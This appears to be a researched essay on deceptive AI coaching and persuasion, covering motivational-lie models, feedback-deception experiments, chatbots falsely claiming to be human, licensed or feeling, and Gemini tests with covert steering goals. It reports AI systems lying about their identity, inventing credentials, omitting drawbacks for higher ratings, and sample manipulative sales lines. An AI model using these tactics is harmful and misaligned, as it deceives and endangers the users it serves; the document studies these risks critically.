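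### Why a well-meaning coach might exaggerate

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole worked out how a false belief can help the person who holds it. They consider someone deciding whether to make an effort that costs c now and, with probability θ, brings a benefit V later. She discounts later benefits by an ordinary factor δ. She is also biased towards the present, so she multiplies anything that isn't immediate by a further fraction β.

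When she plans the day before, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future. The bias shrinks them equally, so it doesn't affect her plan, and she wants to make the effort if θ > c/(δV). When the time comes, the cost is immediate and the bias shrinks only the benefit. She then makes the effort only if θ > c/(βδV), which is a higher threshold.

In an invented example, c = 30, V = 100, δ = 1 and β = 0.5. In advance, she wants to try if her chance of success is above 0.3, but on the evening itself she tries only if she thinks it is above 0.6. If her real chance is 0.4, she will stay at home and regret it. A coach that convinces her that the chance is 0.65 gets her to do what she had wanted in advance to do.

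The same lie can also hurt her. If her real chance is 0.2, it leads her to spend 30 on something worth 20 on average. Bénabou and Tirole call this the risk of overconfidence, and the case for exaggerating depends on whether the gain in motivation outweighs it.

They also calculate the ideal exaggeration for someone who believes whatever she hears, when the effort required varies from day to day: the true chance divided by β, or 0.8 for this user. She then values the effort at 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, which is what it is worth, so her two errors cancel out. But if the coach gives the same figure of 0.8 to someone whose β is 0.9, she will accept effort of up to 72 for the same benefit of 40. A coach would therefore have to know each user's weakness of will, as well as her real chances, to choose the right exaggeration.

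Most of the paper is about people who deceive themselves, for instance by dwelling on praise and avoiding reminders of failure. But the same reasoning gives anyone with a stake in another person's performance a motive to deceive that person. A companion paper, *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions*, applies it to parents, teachers, managers and friends. It also applies to a health coach.

### What the argument needs

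The argument depends on her bias towards the present. If she has no such bias (β = 1), accurate information never makes her worse off in this model. The argument also depends on her being unsure of her abilities, because otherwise a false message couldn't change what she believes about them.

Exaggerated praise also increases effort only if feeling more capable makes trying seem more worthwhile. This is often untrue when the reward is pass or fail. A student who feels sure of passing may stop revising, and Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why some people play down their past successes. A target of 8,000 steps is also pass or fail, so "You are nearly at your goal" might send the user out for a walk, or it might persuade her that a short stroll is enough. In the second case, a coach willing to lie for her benefit would have to understate her progress.

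Finally, she has to believe the coach. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people partly see through their own habit of forgetting bad news, and their formula works just as well for a coach that hides it. Let q be the share of days on which she really does well, and h the share of bad days that the coach passes off as good. The chance that a "good day" message is true is then

q / (q + (1 − q)h)

If she does well on 3 days in 10, the results are:

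| Bad days passed off as good | Chance that a "good day" message is true |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 30% |

In the last row, she learns nothing new from the message. This hurts her on her good days, when she deserves encouragement but can no longer trust it. Bénabou and Tirole compare her situation to that of a child whose parents praise everything. A chatbot coach that congratulates its user after every session has the same problem, however warm or inventive its praise.

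Whether hiding all bad news is better than honesty depends on how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If difficulty is spread evenly from zero to a level that would put off even a confident person, honesty is always better. Hiding bad news can be better for people with weak willpower if tasks hard enough to put off someone of middling confidence are rare. People may also keep deceiving themselves when honesty would serve them better.

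Bénabou and Tirole note that if people were never sceptical of their own flattering beliefs, self-delusion would be easy and, judged beforehand, always beneficial. The economic case for kind lies is therefore strongest for the most trusting users, who are also the easiest to exploit.

### Cyclists racing a faster version of themselves

Sports scientists have run clean tests of whether deceiving people can help them. In *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance*, Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2012) had nine trained male cyclists ride 4,000 metres on a stationary bike as fast as they could. After a practice ride and a baseline ride, each man raced twice against an on-screen figure that supposedly reproduced his baseline. The figure was accurate in one race, but in the other its power output was secretly 2% higher. The researchers chose 2% because it was the smallest change that mattered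 and the cyclists were unlikely to notice it.

The men averaged 361.6 seconds at baseline, 358.9 against the accurate figure and 355.4 against the false one. Deceiving them therefore saved 3.5 seconds, or 1.0%, compared with accurate feedback. Their ratings of effort, on a scale that ends at 20, also rose from 18.2 at baseline to 19.6 when they were deceived.

In a second experiment, *Exploring the performance reserve* (2017), Stone's group tested a larger deception on ten cyclists. Racing a figure with 2% more power cut their average time from 360.8 to 357.1 seconds. With 5% more power, the average was 358.2 seconds, not significantly better than baseline, probably because a rival who pulls too far ahead is no longer believable or beatable.

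Neither experiment included cyclists who knew that they were racing a faster figure. Jones, Williams and colleagues (2016) added such a group in *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained*. They had 17 trained men ride 16.1 kilometres against a figure 2% faster than their own best ride. The researchers told nine of the men that the figure was faster and the other eight that it showed their best ride. They told the deceived group the truth before a final ride alone.

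| Group | Best ride alone beforehand | Against the faster figure | Ride alone afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told the truth | 26:31 | 26:15 | 26:40 |
| Deceived | 26:40 | 26:22 | 26:34 |

Both groups rode faster against the figure, by about the same amount, and both then lost the gain. With so few riders, the experiment could easily have missed a small extra benefit from lying, and it used a longer race than Stone's. Still, this comparison matters most for a defence of deception, and the honest version worked about as well as the deceptive one.

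In an earlier study by Shei's group, cyclists stayed faster than baseline in a further ride after learning of the deception. This seemed to show a lasting benefit, but they were racing the same faster figure again. Jones and colleagues objected that having an opponent could explain the whole gain, and Shei, Adamic and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on that paper, accepted that it might explain part of the gain. Either way, the result is weak evidence for the value of the lie, because the cyclists kept up their speed while knowing the truth.

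*The Influence of Mid-Event Deception on Psychophysiological Status and Pacing* (Taylor and Smith, 2017) offers some evidence on the other side. Ten triathletes cycled at 5% more power than in their baseline race, believing that they were matching it, and then ran faster than they had at baseline. This shows a benefit that lasted into the next stage of the same event, not a lasting change in habits.

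### The helpful lies are mostly unflattering

The lie made the cyclists think they had once ridden faster than they had, so the pace seemed within reach. But it also made their current ride look worse than it was, and nobody told them they were doing well.

Rehabilitation researchers have also used false feedback. People with long-term disabilities often keep moving in ways that work around an injury, partly from habit and partly because they overestimate how hard a task is or fear failing at it. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) describes an experiment in which 51 people learned a pinching movement while a screen exaggerated the errors of their finger and thumb. The same researchers had earlier used distorted feedback to increase strength and range of movement. Because everyone in the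 pinching experiment was able-bodied, it can't establish how a stroke patient with little confidence would respond to seeing her mistakes magnified.

There is less evidence that flattery works. *Effect of Environmental and Feedback Interventions on Pacing Profiles in Cycling*, a meta-analysis, found no significant effect of positive feedback on cyclists' power, though the secretly faster opponent did raise it. Stone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Micklewright and colleagues in which cyclists completed two 20-kilometre rides with a display that overstated their speed by 5%. On a third ride, with an accurate display, they tried to match the speeds they thought they could manage. They couldn't, and slowed significantly from kilometre 14 onwards, which shows the overconfidence in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

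The evidence for deceptive coaching doesn't easily transfer to a coach that rounds up a user's progress. It comes mostly from athletes who had agreed to go as fast as they could and who worked harder because they believed they were falling behind.

### False heartbeats

Some wearable devices aim to calm people by imitating a slow pulse on the skin. The idea is that people tend to mistake a signal that resembles a heartbeat for their own. In an experiment that Costa summarises, 72 people took maths tests under pressure while wearing a device called BoostMeUp. Those who felt a slow beat became less anxious and scored better, while a fast beat had the opposite effects.

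A wristband called doppel produced a similar result before a public speech. According to PsyPost's *heartbeat like vibration can reduce anxiety associated public speaking*, researchers told two groups of 25 people that the band would monitor their blood pressure. They left it switched off for one group and gave the other a beat slower than their resting pulse. Anxiety rose significantly less in the group that felt the beat.

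Both experiments covered a single stressful task. The review *Wearables in ADHD* describes an eight-week trial of doppel in 49 young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One group felt vibrations linked to their heart rate and the other felt a fixed pattern. Anxiety fell and focus improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Any steady vibration may help, or people may have improved over time or because they expected to.

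It isn't clear that the slow beat works by deception. In the speech experiment, the plain lie was the story about blood pressure. A person can find a slow rhythm soothing, like slow music, without believing that it is their own pulse. If the device works this way, a maker could describe it truthfully without making it less effective. The results that Costa and PsyPost describe can't settle this, because neither experiment compared people who knew what the device did with people who didn't.

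### Step counts that were 40% wrong

Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) report the experiment closest to a commercial walking coach in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*. They gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. The watch showed no step count in the first week. For the next four weeks, one group saw an accurate count, one saw a count 40% too low and one saw a count 40% too high. A fourth group saw an accurate count and also took a short online course about how beliefs about exercise can affect health.

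The understated count harmed the people who saw it. Compared with people shown the accurate count, they came to think of their activity as less adequate, ate more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables, and reported worse mental health and lower self-esteem. Their resting heart rate rose by about 3.5 beats a minute more than the accurate group's. Their blood pressure also rose relative to that group's, but more than half of the difference came from a fall among those shown the accurate count.

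The overstated count didn't have the opposite effect. People who saw it were no more likely than the accurate group to think they were active enough, and they did no better on most other measures. Their resting heart rate rose by about as much as in the understated group, although the difference from the accurate group fell just short of statistical significance. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that a person who walks 7,000 steps may see little difference between 7,000 and 9,800, since both fall short of the familiar 10,000, whereas 4,200 looks low. An overstated count above 10,000 might have worked better.

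None of the groups walked significantly more or less, so four weeks of step counts that were wrong by thousands a day failed to change the behaviour a walking coach is meant to change. This result differs sharply from that of the cyclists who chased a faster figure, but they had a race to finish and only had to push themselves for half an hour at most.

These results are tentative because Zahrt and colleagues were exploring rather than testing one prediction, measured many outcomes and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Several effects only just reached significance. The overstated count's failure to help matters more than any single harm from the understated one, because anyone defending kind lies needs evidence that they help.

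### Does honest encouragement work as well?

The group that took the course did better on several measures than the group that only received accurate counts. The course used three short videos and some exercises to teach people to notice physical effort they usually overlooked, such as housework, and to give themselves credit for it as exercise. Participants became more satisfied with their activity levels and reported being better able to manage everyday tasks. They didn't walk more either, and people who have just watched videos on the power of positive beliefs may feel some pressure to report positive ones.

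Zahrt and colleagues also cite an older experiment with hotel room attendants who didn't know that their work already met exercise guidelines. A month after researchers told some of them so, that group's weight, body fat and blood pressure had fallen compared with a control group's. The message was true, and it was encouraging because it was news to them. But honest encouragement doesn't always work. One later attempt to change people's beliefs about exercise failed to do so, and another produced no health benefits in healthy adolescents.

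A designer can easily copy this approach. The coach could tell the user her true step count and add that the stairs she climbed at work count as exercise too. A language model is well suited to finding true, relevant facts like this in her records. Jones's results with cyclists suggest that she may not need a lie about a rival's speed either, since a challenge she knows is hard can motivate her just as well.

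### When the user finds out

These experiments provide little evidence about users discovering the deception, because the researchers tried to prevent it. Zahrt and colleagues told participants not to use other step counters and excluded from their analysis anyone who strongly suspected that the count was false. They excluded 11 people at least partly for this reason, some of whom had used another app or compared steps with friends, as an ordinary user might in the first week.

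Jones and colleagues revealed the deception, and the next ride was no slower than the baseline, which is mildly reassuring about performance. But a volunteer who learns from a scientist that one race was rigged is in a very different position from someone who finds that her watch has been giving her false feedback for a year. The watch's owner may reasonably doubt its heart-rate alerts as well. If she quits using the coach, she also misses the walks that honest feedback would have encouraged.

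Smaller lies are harder to discover but bring less benefit. Trained cyclists gained a few seconds from a 2% lie. For a woman who walks 5,200 steps, 2% is only about 100 steps.

### Wrong self-knowledge and medical risk

People also use feedback to decide when to stop. Stone and colleagues interpret pacing as partly protective, with the brain adjusting effort so that the body never uses up its reserves. Their deceived cyclists used more of those reserves near the end of the race. This may be acceptable for fit men in a laboratory, but for someone with undiagnosed heart disease, the lie would remove a safeguard when she needed it.

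Zahrt and colleagues accepted only people whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested that they could exercise safely. A commercial app reaches many people who would not pass that screening. An inflated step count may also mislead people its designer did not mean to deceive, such as the user's doctor. If a patient says she walks 9,800 steps a day when she walks 7,000, her doctor may misjudge the cause of her high blood pressure, or increase a dose when advice to walk more would have been enough. A slow artificial pulse could distract someone from noticing that her own is racing.

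These are reasons to treat some information differently. An opponent's speed in a game affects little outside the game, but people use step counts, heart rates and blood sugar readings to make decisions that the designer will never see. Harm from false figures could also affect the legal position, since European Union rules on manipulative AI depend partly on significant harm.

### Agreeing in advance to be misled

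The participants in these experiments consented to take part, but not to being lied to. Stone's cyclists thought the study was about how consistent their performances were. Zahrt's participants thought they were helping to make step counters more accurate. Ethics committees approved the deception, and researchers explained it afterwards. Zahrt and colleagues say that deceiving people to change their beliefs about exercise would be unethical outside research.

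A user might agree to false feedback beforehand. For example, a walking app could offer a setting that lets the coach exaggerate now and then. People do something similar when they set a kitchen clock ten minutes fast. Bénabou and Tirole's model explains why someone might want this, since a person planning tomorrow's walk knows she will be tempted to skip it.

Her consent makes the lie less effective. If she knows that the coach always adds 40%, she can divide by 1.4, and if she knows that it reports every bad day as good, she learns nothing from its praise. Her consent weakens an occasional lie less. If the coach reports 1 bad day in 10 as good, 81% of its good news is still true, but the lie can help her on only 1 bad day in 10.

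In the same model, she might prefer to commit herself to the truth. Bénabou and Tirole point out that some people would be better off if they couldn't hide bad news from themselves, and that friends and therapists can help by remembering what a person would rather forget. A coach that never rounds up could help in the same way.

Consent works best when the deception is narrow. A cyclist could agree to race a virtual opponent set anywhere from her best speed to 3% above it, without knowing the exact figure on a given day. She would know the range, and the uncertainty could still push her to ride harder. She wouldn't have agreed to be shown a false heart rate, and she could switch the opponent off before any ride.

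Open-ended permission to give false feedback is much harder to defend when an AI coach learns which messages to send from the results of earlier ones. When the user consents, nobody knows which lies will prove most effective, so nobody can tell her what she is agreeing to.

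## Bots that claim to be human, qualified or to have feelings

A wrong step count misleads the user about herself. A coach can also mislead her about what she is talking to.

| False claim | The walking coach's version | What the system gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being human | "Yes, I'm a real person. I'm on the evening shift." | The patience and courtesy that people show each other, and may not show a machine |
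| Having a human life story | "I hated walking too, until my knee operation." | Rapport, and a reason to come back for more of the story |
| Holding a professional licence | "As a physiotherapist, I'd say your knee can take it." | Authority, so that she asks fewer questions |
| Having feelings or needs | "I felt a bit lost when you skipped yesterday." | A sense of obligation, which makes the coach harder to ignore or leave |

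A user may believe one of these claims without the others. She may know that she is talking to software and still think that a physiotherapist checks its advice, or that it is sad when she stays at home. No chatbot has had a knee operation or holds a physiotherapist's licence. Whether software could have feelings is more open to argument, but a coaching bot that sends "I felt a bit lost" because it brings users back would send it whether or not it was true.

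### What honesty cost in early experiments

In *Engagement vs. Deceit* (2009), Bickmore and colleagues tested the effect of giving a life story to an animated exercise counsellor that people talked to every day. The counsellor told stories to one group as its own history and to another as things that had happened to people it knew. The group that heard the first-person stories enjoyed the conversations more and completed more of them, but didn't rate the counsellor as significantly more dishonest.

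This is some evidence that a false biography keeps people engaged, though more conversations don't necessarily mean more exercise. The counsellor didn't know any people, so the third-person stories were fiction too, and the comparison isn't cleanly between a lie and the truth.

The largest loss from disclosing that a caller is a bot was in a study of telephone sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put them slightly below the inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.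 The loss was smaller if the chatbot identified itself later, but a late disclosure is less useful to someone deciding whether to keep listening.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, used a prisoner's dilemma game. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. They do well if both cooperate, but either can do better by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot, and truthfully told about half of them which it was.

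People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, because the bots were better at keeping cooperation going. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosing that a bot was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot as a human made no difference.

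Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might accept being deceived in return for better cooperation. A bot can't ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the jury, unlike someone who answers a bot's sales call, knows that something is hidden.

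#### Asking for donations

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, a chatbot asked 790 people to give some of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. Each person saw its messages under the name "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". The label hardly affected what people believed. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% thought they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw "Jessie".

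People who believed Jessie was human had about one and a half times the odds of donating. But the belief may not have caused the donations, because the researchers could randomise only the label, not what people believed. Someone who finds a conversation warm may be more inclined both to think Jessie is human and to donate.

People who saw the plain name "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. With the same reservation, this suggests that a bot that poses unconvincingly as a human may persuade fewer people than one openly labelled as a bot.

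### Tests with current models

Four in five of Shi's participants were only light users of chatbots, but people are now much more familiar with them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a current OpenAI model that argued for a government policy, and found that a label no longer made much difference.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
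| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no effect, probably because 98–99% of people in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The instructions told them something new, including which side the chatbot would argue for and that it was supposed to hide its aim. The experiment can't separate the effects of these details, but it suggests that people who already recognise a chatbot need to know what it is trying to do.

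Telling people that a chatbot is an AI may not help much when it flatters them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. A plain AI label made no detectable difference. Labels that warned of sycophancy slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people.

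*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises several other studies that did find a penalty for disclosure, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust when they disclosed that they had used AI. These results are compatible with the newer ones if a label matters mainly when it corrects a mistaken assumption. Someone who gets a phone call or a personal letter is likely to assume that it comes from a person, so the 2026 experiments don't show that a chatbot making sales calls could now identify itself without a penalty.

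Hiding a chatbot can also harm the company that does it. *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use* (McGuire, De Cremer and colleagues, 2023) found that prospective customers judged a company less ethical if it concealed its chatbots. Employees who had to keep up the pretence were more inclined to leave, and recruiters offered worse opportunities to people who had worked for such a company. But most of this harm occurs only if people find out, so the company's incentive to lie depends on the chance of discovery, as it did for the coach that inflated its feedback.

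### Koko and the Reddit experiment

The peer-support service Koko became a well-known case of identity deception, probably undeservedly. In October 2022, it let people answering requests for emotional support edit, send or reject drafts written by OpenAI's GPT-3. About 4,000 people received roughly 30,000 of these messages and rated them higher than messages humans had written alone.

Koko's co-founder Rob Morris then posted that the messages stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Morris said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that "people" meant himself and his team. He said Koko had told users about the bot when they joined, and that each message carried a note saying it was written with Koko Bot. If so, the remaining doubts are how well people in distress understood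 this and whether Koko should have run the test without an ethics review.

Morris's original thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, also suggests why the claim to be human is valuable. He thought sympathy from software felt empty because the software had no experiences of its own and made no real effort for the person. If people believe a chatbot is human, they credit it with time and effort that nobody gave.

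University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They posted more than 1,700 comments, according to Live Science. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The counsellor account falsely claimed to be both human and professionally qualified.

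The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, but that this team had manipulated people without asking. The university called the risks minimal but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee.

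Reddit banned the accounts and told the forum it was preparing "formal legal demands", as 404 Media reported. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The researchers concluded in their draft paper, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that language models "can be highly persuasive in real-world contexts". But they never disclosed that AI had written the comments, so the experiment can't establish how much the false identities added. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot shifted opinions by about 13 points even though almost all participants knew it was a chatbot, so the invented trauma may have been unnecessary as well as wrong.

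### How the claims arise

In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked seven characters on five chatbot services whether they were human, and she quotes their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. Five claimed to be human, though one of them, a time traveller on Kindroid, said only "mostly". A character on Nastia described itself as "fully flesh and blood", while another there said it wasn't quite human but felt "very much alive". The assistant Pi said plainly that it was an AI. Seven answers are too few to show how common such claims are, but they do show that such claims are still easy to find.

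#### Role-play instructions

Chatbots usually receive written instructions before a conversation starts, and these may include a character to play. In *Disclosure By Design*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) measured how much a character changes the answers to questions like "Are you a human?" They asked six text models 20 versions of these questions.

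When the instructions described a helpful assistant, most models admitted to being AI almost every time. When they described a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. It fell further if the instructions told the model to stay in character. When they told it never to admit to being AI, no text model admitted it more than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to those instructions raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

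The researchers counted both evasive answers and outright lies as failures to disclose, so these figures don't show how often the models lied. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are no longer the latest. But Phillips's exchanges suggest that, in some products, playing a character still leads bots to answer dishonestly.

Role-play has legitimate uses, and someone who has chosen to talk to a time traveller may not want constant reminders that the character isn't real. Gausen and colleagues therefore distinguish an AI's role from its identity. A chatbot can answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is a role, but it should drop the role and answer honestly when someone asks whether it is human. This seems a reasonable compromise, since one honest answer does little to spoil the fiction and may prevent serious harm to a user who really isn't sure.

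#### Invented qualifications

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, studied false professional claims in 16 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Diep asked each model about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. With no role, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When told to be a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician, they acknowledged it in an average of 36.2% of answers.

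The neurosurgeon persona was the least likely to disclose that it was AI, doing so in only 3.8% of its first answers, compared with 35.4% for the financial adviser. In one conversation, it claimed a background of medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. It also discussed the limits of its knowledge, which could make the false biography more convincing, since users may take modesty as a sign of a trustworthy expert.

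The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. In a separate test of the neurosurgeon, Diep tried three changes:

| Change to the instructions | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The models could often play the role and still tell the truth, but a general request for honesty wasn't enough to make them do it. The specific instruction raised one model's rate by 89.5 percentage points but lowered another's by 8. Larger models weren't reliably more open than smaller ones.

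In 2025, the Consumer Federation of America complained to American regulators that "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms claimed to be licensed. Falsely claiming to be a licensed therapist is especially dangerous because someone who believes the claim may put off seeing a real therapist.

#### Human text and design decisions

Language models learn from text by people, who have bodies, families and careers, so they can repeat human claims about having them. Shi's much simpler chatbot is a clear example. It took many of its replies from earlier conversations in which people had asked each other for donations, and its appeals included personal stories. In one example from the researchers' list, the speaker and a brother had replaced birthday gifts with donations. A donor could therefore see the label "Jessie (bot)" above a story that only a human could truthfully tell.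 This may help explain why a third of those who saw the label thought Jessie was human.

Designers also add human touches on purpose. Google gave Duplex, a voice assistant that makes restaurant bookings by phone, the "um"s and "ah"s of human speech. Bickmore's team invented a life story for its counsellor to try to keep people exercising. Gausen and colleagues say there are strong market incentives to simulate a person, since many people want companionship from AI. They also note that Character.AI displays "This is A.I." in small type, possibly to preserve the illusion while technically meeting disclosure rules.

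A developer who tells a model that it has 25 years of surgical experience has written a false claim. A developer who gives it only a name and an age has not, but after these experiments can hardly call the model's false claims unforeseeable. Training rewards can add to the problem without any such instruction. If users stay longer with a coaching bot that says it missed them, rewarding the model for longer conversations will favour that message.

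### Do users already know?

The companies' best defence is that users know they are talking to a machine and enjoy the pretence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support the claim that users know, at least for adults who knowingly open a chat window. But the same results show that knowing didn't make people any less persuadable. It also doesn't protect them from the other false claims, since a user who knows that her coach is software may still trust its supposed medical training.

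Outside an obvious chat window, people may not be able to tell whether they are talking to a bot or a person. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 53% of the people who had talked to a human adviser thought it was an AI, no better than guessing. Bots that pose as people therefore also harm real people, who are less likely to be believed when they say they are human. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised this worry about r/changemyview, asking whether its members would still trust that they were arguing with each other.

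The evidence that users know they are talking to a bot comes mainly from adults who sign up for online studies. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a user in a very different position, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but it soon scrolled off the screen.

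A permanent notice might have helped him, but someone with dementia may forget it or not connect it with the friendly voice. In *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 publications about robotic health coaches for older adults and found deception among the most frequent concerns. They recommend asking for consent regularly and reminding users about the technology each time.

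A bot's false claim to have feelings could do more harm to children and people with delusions than a false claim to be human, so they may need a different kind of protection. A young child can accept that a coach is a robot and still believe that it will be lonely if she puts the phone away. The label "This is A.I." does not contradict the beliefs of someone who thinks that an AI is conscious and has chosen him for a mission.

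There is little direct evidence on how often chatbots claim to be human, to be qualified or to have feelings. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots acting as therapists. Twenty-four discussed deception or the tendency to treat chatbots as human, and some authors worried that people would use chatbots to reinforce unhealthy stories about themselves. But only 11 articles used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews, so the review is better evidence of experts' concerns than of patients' experiences.

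## Slanted facts, fear and omissions in health and money advice

A coach can be open about being software and still mislead a user about what she should take or buy. Suppose the walking coach's maker earns a commission on a joint supplement and has instructed the coach to get users to try it. If a user mentions that her knee hurts after long walks, the coach could mislead her in several ways.

| Method | The coach's message | What is wrong with it |
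| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective evidence | "In a trial, 60% of people who took it had less knee pain." | So did 55% of those who took a dummy pill |
| Left-out side effects | "Just take one with breakfast." | It interacts with the blood thinner she is on |
| Invented figures | "It halves your risk of needing a new knee." | Nobody has studied this |
| False urgency | "The half-price offer ends tonight." | The same offer starts again tomorrow |
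| Appeal to fear | "Knee pain like yours can end in a wheelchair." | It makes a remote risk sound likely |
| Appeal to guilt | "Your grandchildren need you to look after yourself." | It makes her feel bad without giving her any reason to think the supplement works |

Only the invented figure and the false deadline are plainly untrue. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch the message about breakfast, which could harm her the most.

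In the training experiments, chatbots learned to leave out drawbacks because users rated them higher for it. A company can get the same behaviour without training by writing a goal into the chatbot's standing instructions, which users don't normally see. The model then selects what to mention based on that goal. It has usually already learned the arguments for and against a product, so it can easily present only one side.

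### Google DeepMind's fund and supplement tests

The largest experiment on this kind of advice is the Gemini 3 Pro study by Akbulut and colleagues. It consisted of nine smaller studies, covering policy, finance and health in each of three countries.

In the finance task, people thought they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the American and British versions, the steady fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. After learning more about the funds, people divided the money again. They could then keep a real bonus of $1 or £1, or stake some of it on their chosen strategy, supposedly with a chance of doubling it or losing half.

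In the health task, participants compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. Participants could spend some of their bonus on a trial supply of the one they preferred.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three sources of information:

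- **Explicit steering:** Gemini had a covert goal of promoting one option, and its instructions told it to use particular manipulative cues.
- **A covert goal alone:** Gemini had the same kind of goal, but its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Flip cards:** People read short written points and didn't talk to a chatbot. The cards were one-sided too, with three points in favour of one option and three against the other.

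The table gives the share of people who changed in the intended direction, calculated from the study's counts. A view "strengthened" if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to full agreement, and "reversed" if someone who had leaned the other way changed sides.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Covert goal alone | Explicit steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
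| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. The odds that someone's view strengthened were 3.5 times as high with a covert goal alone as with the cards, and 4.8 times as high with explicit steering. Odds compare the people who changed with those who didn't, so these ratios are larger than the ratios between the percentages. The effect on real money was much smaller but still statistically significant. In policy and health, the differences in spending were not significant.

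In health, Gemini with only a covert goal strengthened the views of fewer people than the cards did. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were far more persuasive than the finance cards, which imitated analysts' opinions, so this result doesn't show that people are hard to mislead about health. With a covert goal alone, people rated Gemini's knowledge of supplements 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for funds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would also explain why people found it repetitive.

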